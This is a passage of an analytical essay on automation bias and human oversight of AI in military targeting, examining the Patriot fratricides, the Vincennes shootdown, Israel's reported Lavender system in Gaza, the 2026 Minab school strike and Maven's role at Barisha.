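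Other studies have asked military personnel what they think of AI, without testing whether they follow its advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly changes several features of a scenario at once and estimates how much each one affects the answers. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that nearly 100 officers rated nine imaginary uses of AI in a major war, giving more than 800 ratings.

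Average trust, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, when the AI caused the most civilian deaths.

These officers did not trust AI unconditionally. But many of the imaginary systems were not decision-support systems, and a survey rating does not show how an officer would treat a particular recommendation during an attack. In a follow-up survey, nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. Youth and familiarity with technology are therefore unlikely to explain why the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice.

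In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those who received a robot's advice described following it blindly, and some who agreed with it gave their own reasons. These accounts are weak evidence of what influenced them, because people who have deferred to a machine may believe they reached the conclusion themselves.

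Bad advice can also affect people's judgement after they stop receiving it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three non-military experiments in which people classified images or patterns with help from a biased AI. In one experiment, participants' errors did not decrease once they worked without the AI, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent months with a faulty targeting system might therefore reproduce its mistakes in a supposedly independent check.

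### The Patriot losses of 2003

Official inquiries provide evidence from decisions with real stakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people.

A Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Patriot system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's display showed a missile of this type coming straight towards them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

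The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of friendly signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

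In the other case, a Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, studied both losses for the US Army Research Laboratory. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but operators' training did not cover this. The general who commissioned the study worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces that trust to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and warns against blaming the crews too much.

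The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. They shot down only about one in 20,000 of those flights but, as with the flagged civilians in the earlier example, the few errors made up a sizeable share of the engagements. Two of the 11 targets that US batteries engaged were friendly. A crew could have known that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile without realising that nearly one in five engagements would be against their own side.

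The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission by acting on a wrong classification. But excessive trust was only part of the cause. The crew had little evidence with which to dispute the classification, because the aircraft sent no identification signal, the crew lacked identification codes and its link to headquarters was weak. A more sceptical crew might have used more of the minute it had to decide, but it would still have had no second source.

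### What the USS Vincennes displayed

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis, the ship's combat system, recognised the plane as civilian and the crew disregarded that identification.

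The official record does not support the account that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, because the system did not identify types of aircraft. In a review included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, notes that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this and that it remained a matter for human judgement.

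Aegis collected accurate data about the airliner's flight. The plane was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, and it had been climbing. But shortly before the captain's decision, a crew member reported that its altitude was falling. Three others supported this, though perhaps not independently. Crowe suggested that the navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, so that a crew would not have to work out the direction under pressure. Crowe had initially repeated the mistaken report in public, saying that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

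The identification signals were more confusing. The ship picked up a Mode III transponder signal from the airliner, but Crowe pointed out that a hostile aircraft could also send one to disguise itself. At least once, the equipment also registered a Mode II signal with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending a Mode II signal. The equipment may have picked up another aircraft, because an operator had pointed it at the area around the airport and had to adjust its range by hand to follow a moving target. A crew member announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

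The Vincennes crew believed a human report about the aircraft's altitude that contradicted accurate machine data, but trusted a misleading signal from their equipment about its identity. The altitude error is partly the reverse of the Patriot cases, in which people acted on a machine's error. It is better described as "misreading" than "algorithm aversion", though, because Aegis had given no advice about what the aircraft was.

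Correct readings might not have changed the outcome. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, during a battle with Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft kept approaching without answering warnings. Crowe thought the altitude report alone was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. Crowe was judging a crew from his own service, but the investigation does show that the captain had many other reasons to expect an attack.

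### From test participants to commanders

The captain of the Vincennes was in a similar position to a commander reviewing a target file, because subordinates read the instruments and told him what they meant. Crowe considered it "impossible in the heat of battle to double check every piece of data", and a captain who relied on the team was doing what the navy expected. The cadets in the experiments looked at the aircraft or the armed person for themselves, so none of these experiments shows what happens when an analyst accepts a machine's error and passes it to a commander as the staff's own assessment.

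If officers trust information more when it comes from a person, as the Israeli results suggest, a machine's target nomination may gain credibility simply because an analyst presents it. A commander who is wary of AI may then approve the nomination without applying that wariness, particularly if the file does not show which parts came from the system. The extra trust is justified if the analyst has checked the output thoroughly.

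The aircraft experiment also differs from headquarters work in ways that probably make automation bias look rarer than it would be there. Participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, so they had a judgement to defend, whereas a commander usually sees the label first. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A force would presumably use only a system that had done much better in tests, and its staff might work with it for months. People seem most likely to stop checking after long experience of correct outputs. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are to be expected when a display leaves out a clinic or a baker's van and nothing prompts anyone to ask about it.

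Other differences could make a commander less prone to error than a cadet. Commanders have more experience, can question analysts and legal advisers, and in a planned attack have far longer than ten seconds to decide. They are also accountable for the deaths that follow. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with mid-career and senior officers, and suggest experiments with teams. Without those studies, the 8.3% error rate is not a reliable basis for predicting how often a commander would approve a wrong nomination.

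The experiments show that military personnel can resist a machine's advice, and that their reliance on it varies with what they can see for themselves and what they know about its testing. A headquarters can influence both, and can also weaken that resistance through its instructions. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if standard procedures direct personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, even if no operator is biased towards machines.

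## How orders, thresholds and approval procedures limit refusal

Suppose the commander in the warehouse example trusts the software as much as its accuracy warrants. She has read the file, doubts that the building is a drone store and wants to wait a day. But her orders treat any building that scores above 0.9 as confirmed, permit up to ten civilian deaths for each drone store and require her headquarters to approve 50 targets a day. She can still refuse, but she would be relying on a doubt she cannot prove when three instructions from her superiors favour attacking. She would also have to find another target to meet the quota.

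The people who wrote the orders had made most of the decision before the nomination reached her, so automation bias plays no part in this. Israel's campaign in Gaza is the best-documented case of such orders being used with AI systems. The campaign began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the Israeli military denies important parts of it.

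### What Israeli officers say, and what the military denies

*Stop Saying “AI”* notes that information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The fullest account, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), draws on anonymous interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described software that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and covered the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets.

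The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this picture. They told the Guardian, which had received the same accounts, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe the required procedure. An analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

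The IDF calls the claim that these systems select targets autonomously "completely false", but the officers did not allege that. They said that people approved the targets after very little review. The IDF statement also describes what the regulations require, which does not establish what each unit did in October 2023. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

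Two later investigations help test both accounts. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports the findings of a New York Times team that interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

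Reports in The New York Times and The Washington Post give some support to each side's account of Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials told The New York Times about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender, which fits the IDF's description. Three people told The Washington Post that Lavender scores each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group. A database can include scores, so both descriptions may be accurate, but the scores are hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist.

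| Claim | Who made it, and on what basis | The IDF's position | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers, to +972 Magazine | There was no such "kill list" | How many of them the IDF attacked |
| It was right about 90% of the time | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred people | Lavender does not predict who is a militant | How the checkers established the right answers |
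| Checking a junior suspect took about 20 seconds | A senior officer, "B.", about his own work | An analyst must examine every target independently | How many units worked this way |
| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant | Two officers, to +972 Magazine; an order that Kingsley and colleagues verified with other officers | The rules changed after 7 October, but each strike had its own assessment | How often officers used the full allowance |
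| AI-assisted work produced 100 targets a day, against 50 a year before | Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, speaking publicly about 2021 | It has itself advertised the faster pace | How many of the targets were sound |

According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a sample of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The reported "10% error rate" is therefore the share of flagged people who had no such affiliation, though most reports leave this unclear. If that rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them were not affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also ran a government, and affiliation with it is a looser category than membership of its military wing. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

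The claim of 20-second reviews is the most disputed. Wolf, who uses the Lavender report only as an illustration, notes that its factual basis is debated. The best evidence against the claim is The Washington Post's finding that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours, at least nine times as long as B.'s reviews.

Yet some testimony in the same investigation supports B.'s account. One person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is the check B. described. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Three officers told the New York Times that some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation. Other units confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing the person talk about their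 role in Hamas's military wing. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender.

The 20 seconds B. described also covered only the identity check, and expected civilian harm was examined afterwards. The claim is therefore probably wrong as a description of how the IDF generally approved strikes, but believable for some units dealing with junior suspects early in the war. The number of such strikes is unknown. Readers also can't tell whether the same anonymous officers spoke to more than one outlet, so three similar reports may contain fewer than three independent accounts.

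### Choices made before a target reaches the commander

Lavender's threshold varied. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of targets depended on where the bar for a Hamas operative was set. When the bar was low, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

Lowering the threshold makes the 90% figure unreliable even if the original check was sound. Suppose 90% of the first 20,000 people flagged are militants, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. The share of militants among all 37,000 falls to about 76%, and the number of people wrongly flagged rises from 2,000 to 8,800. An officer who has not been given a newer figure may still trust the system at 90%.

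Demand for targets lowered the threshold. Eleven officers and officials told the New York Times that the air force had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Five officers said many intelligence staff were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. A source from the IDF's targeting division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If an officer is expected to propose 20 targets a day and rejects four, he has to prepare four more, so being careful gives him more work.

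Doctrine also supported this pressure. Before the war, Yossi Sariel, who commanded the signals intelligence unit that developed these tools, had written a book describing people as a "human bottleneck" in producing and approving targets. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects in general to treating human judgement as an obstacle to remove, because that judgement is a safeguard.

A limit on civilian deaths can also work as a permission. The IDF had four levels of permitted risk: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, its leadership made the highest level the standard and authorised mid-ranking officers to use it, including against the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers could rarely risk ten or more civilian deaths. Generals or politicians approved strikes that endangered more than 100 people when the target was one of a handful of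 senior Hamas leaders.

A source said that an order called "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. A former official said that in his time, a strike on a house with that prediction would not always have been approved. Someone still had to judge whether killing the particular man was worth five lives. The order, as the source described it, had already settled that judgement for everyone on the list, so the officer only had to check the predicted deaths against the limit of five. The IDF insists that it weighs each strike individually and never by category.

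On 8 October, a further order allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials described this as a cap on the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor whom the New York Times consulted, said that mid-ranking officers might see it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later.

The effect of any such limit depends on the estimate officers compare with it. Seventeen soldiers and officials said that the IDF routinely used a simple model when it lacked better data. The model divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each sector, and assumed that the same share had left each building in that sector. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

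On 16 November 2023, the IDF struck a house in a largely deserted district while trying to destroy a tunnel. The model's estimate would have been only a handful of people inside. Two brothers who survived said that 52 relatives were sheltering there and at least 42 died. An officer could have correctly applied a limit of 20 to the estimate for that house.

The number of sources required affects how easily an officer can refuse a strike. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources before it entered the target bank. Lavender's predictions needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people told The Washington Post that the IDF cut this to one at the outset of the war, and another said that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work". An officer could cite the two-source rule to reject a file that lacked a second source, but without the rule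 would have to hold up the strike because of personal misgivings.

Stopping a strike requires someone with the authority to do it and recent information. In Gaza, a strike needed approval from senior commanders only if it was near a sensitive site, such as a school, or exceeded the limits. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the attack. In November 2023, the IDF bombed a building seven hours after last checking where a money changer was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. The air force was supposed to recheck its estimates of civilian presence but did not always do so.

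Adding people could be much easier. One source said that when attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 names to the system that tracked people to their homes, on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank.

Procedures can also make refusing more work than approving. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said they had to treat Lavender's identification of a militant essentially as an order, with no requirement to examine the intelligence behind it. An officer who disagreed would have had to examine that intelligence on his own initiative to find a reason for refusing. The IDF's written procedure places the burden on approval instead, since a suggestion becomes a target only after someone has found independent grounds for it.

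Even a small amount of paperwork for each refusal can leave an officer too little time to review other nominations carefully. Suppose an officer has an hour to review 30 nominations, and each refusal requires a written justification that takes 15 minutes. Refusing three leaves 15 minutes for the other 27, or about 33 seconds each instead of two minutes.

A refusal may also have little effect. An officer identified as C. said that if an attack did not go ahead, staff moved on to the next target, because "you have another 36,000 waiting". RUSI found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. If there was none, an officer who rejected a civil defence worker as a target would not have stopped the system from later proposing that worker's colleague.

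### How responsibility spreads

Wolf divides the use of a system like Lavender into stages, and different people may be responsible for each. Someone decides that all members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets. Others choose the software to identify them and select the features it looks for. An analyst accepts or rejects each result. Finally, someone locates the person, which in Gaza often meant linking a name to a phone and the phone to a house.

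B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. In such a case, the bomb would hit the wrong family even if the policy on who was a lawful target was right and the phone's owner had been correctly classified as a militant. Each person involved could truthfully say that they had done their own part correctly.

Developers, analysts, lawyers and commanders may rely on one another for checks that nobody has made. Developers expect an analyst to review the output. The analyst may trust the output because the system has passed an accuracy test. A lawyer can judge whether it would be lawful to attack a fighter in a particular house, but has to take the analyst's word that the man is a fighter. The commander receives a file that three groups of specialists have already approved, and it would seem odd to start again.

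Suppose 100 wrong target nominations go through four reviewers in turn, each of whom can catch half of the errors that reach them. About six errors get through if all four check the nominations themselves, but 50 get through if only the first does and the other three trust that review. The file carries four approvals in both cases, so an inspector could not tell them apart by counting signatures.

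In Gaza, the test of a sample of several hundred people may have been the check that everyone else relied on. The officers said that the IDF approved the general use of Lavender's lists after that test, about two weeks into the war. One said the attitude afterwards was that even if you did not know that the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". Such a test can justify confidence in a list as a whole but cannot show which tenth of the people on it are there by mistake. After the test, fewer people were looking for those mistakes.

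Former officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so senior commanders had little chance of knowing. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that the person who prepared the report always knew which it was. Several people also said that the intelligence unit had weakened a tradition that let junior analysts bypass their superiors to warn top commanders.

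The procedure the IDF describes has strengths. The intelligence officers who identify targets do not decide on strikes, so nobody under pressure to produce targets can approve their own, and several professions contribute to the decision. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the Guardian's sources agreed that before the war several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. They also said that pressure for speed grew after 7 October. Dividing the work protects civilians only if each group still makes its own checks under that pressure.

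### Displaced judgement or permissive rules

What the officers described could have happened because people stopped using their own judgement once the system had given an answer, or because commanders chose permissive rules and the system helped to carry them out.

The order of events favours the explanation based on rules. The leadership raised the limit on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If he is right, much of this bombing came before the approval. However, other officers described a longer period, and the accounts are not fully consistent.

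Human decisions could also slow the campaign. B. said that when the limit fell to five civilian deaths for a time, attacks became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in most strikes on low-ranking militants. The number of munitions used fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. Nobody has suggested that the software became more cautious, but ammunition was running low and much of the population had fled, so the tighter rules can't explain the whole drop.

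The short reviews also look like a choice. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's target centre around the clock, and the IDF says that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. If each soldier worked eight hours a day and spent only a tenth of that time on vetting, they would have had about half an hour for each target attacked. This is a very rough figure, because they must also have vetted targets that nobody attacked, and other units proposed targets too. But it is consistent with one intelligence source's defence of the short reviews, which was that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time.

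Permissive rules alone could not have produced the campaign. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were. In 2014 and 2021, according to intelligence sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value after attacking 100 to 200 a day for ten days to three weeks. This shortage limited the bombing without anyone having to order restraint. An order to attack every member of Hamas's military wing would have had much less effect if analysts had still needed to research each name by hand.

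B.'s account also gives some direct evidence that the system displaced officers' judgement. He said that officers checked results more thoroughly at first and stopped after finding that the system was usually right, as people tend to do with reliable automation. He also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. Written orders cannot fully explain the relief he described at not having to judge.

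Both explanations can be true because the rule itself removed the judgement. If the officers' account is accurate, senior commanders decided once, for tens of thousands of people, that a flag and a male voice were enough. That human decision left the officers below them with very little to decide. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) similarly argue that the main failure in military AI more widely lies in the incentives and institutions around the technology, which preserve a human's formal power to veto a target but make real control unlikely.

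Internal records could show how much permissive orders and reliance on Lavender each contributed. If a unit adopted Lavender while its orders stayed the same, and its reviewers then opened fewer sources and rejected fewer people, the software would have displaced their judgement. If the same reviewers passed targets from human analysts just as quickly, permissive orders would be the better explanation. The tightening of the rules on 5 November offers another test. If officers then rejected more strikes because of civilian harm but checked identities as briefly as before, the rules would largely explain the deaths of families around real militants, and reliance on the system would explain more of the attacks on people who were not militants. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that it is difficult to establish a system's role in any particular use of force without privileged access, and in Gaza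 the IDF would hold the records that could settle the question.

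## What investigated strikes in Iran, Syria and Somalia show

The evidence from Gaza covers how officers worked across thousands of strikes. For a few American attacks, journalists and researchers have reconstructed individual decisions, or counted civilian deaths before and after an AI system came into use. The best-documented case is the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war. Critics of AI targeting often cite it, although most of its known causes date back years and involve people and databases.

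### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. It stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and some pupils were the children of officers there. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff called parents and asked them to collect their children.

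Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit. Witnesses cited by Airwars (2026) said this happened between 11:16 and 11:20, but the provincial governor said 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and that the second missile hit that area.

Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have among the countries in the war. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images with signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, including the one that destroyed the school. This looks like an attack on several chosen buildings in one compound, and a stray missile is unlikely to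 explain it.

Some news reports put the death toll as high as 180. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths. Iranian counts rose from about 50 on the day of the strike to around 150 the next day and later to 168. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The explosions had damaged many of the bodies so badly that only DNA tests could identify them, which helps explain why the count changed.

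### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building was once part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, coloured walls were visible in satellite images, and the school's website later showed children playing in front of them. A local business directory also listed the school, and most of this information was publicly available online.

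An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners used to choose targets, according to Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the military's internal inquiry. They spoke to Bloomberg for a September investigation, which Калинин (2026) summarises in *Провал разведки и технологий*. The Decoder gives the same account, citing the Los Angeles Times, and adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who prepared the target did not know it was a school.

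The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. Its age does not fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would have shown a fence that was at least three years old, and probably the coloured walls too. The analyst spotted the change that year. Either nobody checked the image again for signs of civilian use, or someone did and failed to recognise them.

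The error could also have been corrected shortly before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN reporting in which three sources said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the same reporting as a delay to the review. The officials would bear more blame for choosing to ignore warnings than for a delay, which could have come from a backlog.

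By then, few specialists were left to look for civilians near targets. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team fell from ten people to one, and nobody on it checked the Minab site before the strike. US senators quoted by TribLive wrote that budget and staff cuts had deprived military commands, including Central Command, of resources they needed to prevent civilian casualties. NPR (2026) reported the cuts in March but stressed that it could not say they led directly to the strike.

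That caution is sensible, because reviewers had missed the school even before the cuts. But the cuts also stopped work on the no-strike lists, the Pentagon's records of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office responsible, told the Associated Press that people there already knew the list was out of date. A current list would have given the planners a second record to compare with the first.

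### What the accounts say about AI

In March, most sources blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, spoke to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the IRGC compound would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance, and that it probably came from a list Central Command had built over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and staff would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The sources also said that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, which a naval base is not.

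Much of this account describes what reviewers would normally have done rather than what they did that week. Klare describes Central Command's preliminary assessment differently, saying it found that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare also quotes officials who told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

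The two versions may be compatible. Software that proposes or ranks targets needs some record of what each building is, so an old database entry can end up on a new target list. An officer might then mistake the entry for a new finding, even though the classification dated from before the fence went up. None of the accounts shows that this happened at Minab.

Bloomberg's September investigation describes a more definite role for AI. According to people who took part in the inquiry, some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. The expectation was understandable, because Maven combines data from more than 150 sources. But the analyst's note was in a separate tool, and software can find a contradiction only if it holds both records, can tell that they concern the same building, and checks for disagreements between them.

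Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. This is consistent with what the inquiry's participants said. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended while staff made an error of omission by relying on it for a check that it did not make.

The experiments with cadets could not test for errors of this kind, so the Minab inquiry could provide valuable evidence, but little has come out so far. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many staff held this expectation, or whether they included the people who reviewed this target. If the reviewers did not share the expectation, it may have played no part in the strike on the school.

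None of the accounts suggests that software launched the missiles without human approval. They also do not describe what the person who approved the attack saw, such as whether the screen showed the date of the image or when anyone had last checked the entry. Those details would indicate whether that person assessed this building or only a list.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission examining responsibility for the strike found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). According to Anzalone, the mission concluded that US forces had intentionally targeted the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This rules out a missile that missed its target, but leaves open what the planners believed, because they could have aimed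 accurately at a building they had mistaken for a barracks.

The finding also covered a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the same experts accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity.

The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry into the school strike, of which President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us." In May, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). At the same hearing, he described the school as being on an active IRGC base. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

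Airwars' record, last updated on 8 October 2026, still gives the official US position as "under investigation", with no civilian deaths conceded. The US appears to have released nothing since. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

### Which failures at Minab needed AI

If the reports are right, nearly everything that went wrong could also have gone wrong in a headquarters with no AI.

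| What went wrong | Possible without AI? | What AI may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note stayed in a separate tool | Yes | Staff may have thought Maven had brought all the records together |
| Reviewers did not correct the database | Yes | An old entry on a new list may have looked freshly confirmed |
| Planners used old imagery | Yes | Software could have compared it with newer images |
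| Senior officials delayed or ignored a recheck | Yes | Nothing reported |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | No | The lack of a warning could pass for a check |

Even the last failure has a close equivalent without AI. An officer in 1999 might have assumed that the intelligence agency kept its database up to date, just as an officer in 2026 might assume that Maven would flag an old entry. The assumption is easier to make about a system that combines 150 sources on one screen, because it appears to cover every relevant source, whereas an officer with a single paper file knows that it is only one source.

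Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software can compare images of the same place from different years and mark a new wall or entrance. It can also search websites and business directories for every address on a target list, which would take people far too long. Both checks would probably have found the school, so the case for more automation is strong on this point.

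However, Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have sent the target for a further check by computer vision, which can detect small changes between images, if they had noticed an anomaly. At Minab, the anomaly was itself such a change, and a reviewer with only the old information had no reason to request the comparison that would have revealed it. The tool could have detected the error only if staff had run it on every target by default.

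Lawfare makes a different argument against AI, that it lets a force act on bad data faster and more often. A force working at a high pace makes many more attacks before it discovers that some entries in its target data are out of date, and better software for planning strikes doesn't correct those entries.

### A vehicle on the road at Barisha

At Minab, some staff may have counted on a warning that never came. In an earlier case, the software detected something that people had missed, and an attack followed.

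In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), three men were driving through the village about 300 metres away after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the US surveillance was directed at the compound, and the people watching had overlooked the men's vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* draws on interviews by NPR and on *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson that first revealed the system's role.

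Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and their friend Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A force in the middle of a raid has good reason to want to know about one nearby, since it could be bringing armed men. But the detection could not show who was inside or where they were going. Any answer that night had to come from another source or from watching the vehicle a little longer.

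The detection still forced the commander to decide what to do about the vehicle, during a dangerous operation and with most of the cameras pointing elsewhere. No one had noticed the vehicle on the dark road before, and without the detection the three men would probably have driven home. A system that finds more objects than people do creates more such decisions, without necessarily providing the information needed to make them well.

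If the vehicle had carried Islamic State fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives, and few people would now question it. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how long the commander had, whether anyone took a closer look, and whether he considered a warning or a delay, but public accounts do not settle these points. The account of Maven's part in the attack also rests on Manson's reporting, since the Pentagon's reviews of the attack, as far as they are public, concern the claim of harm.

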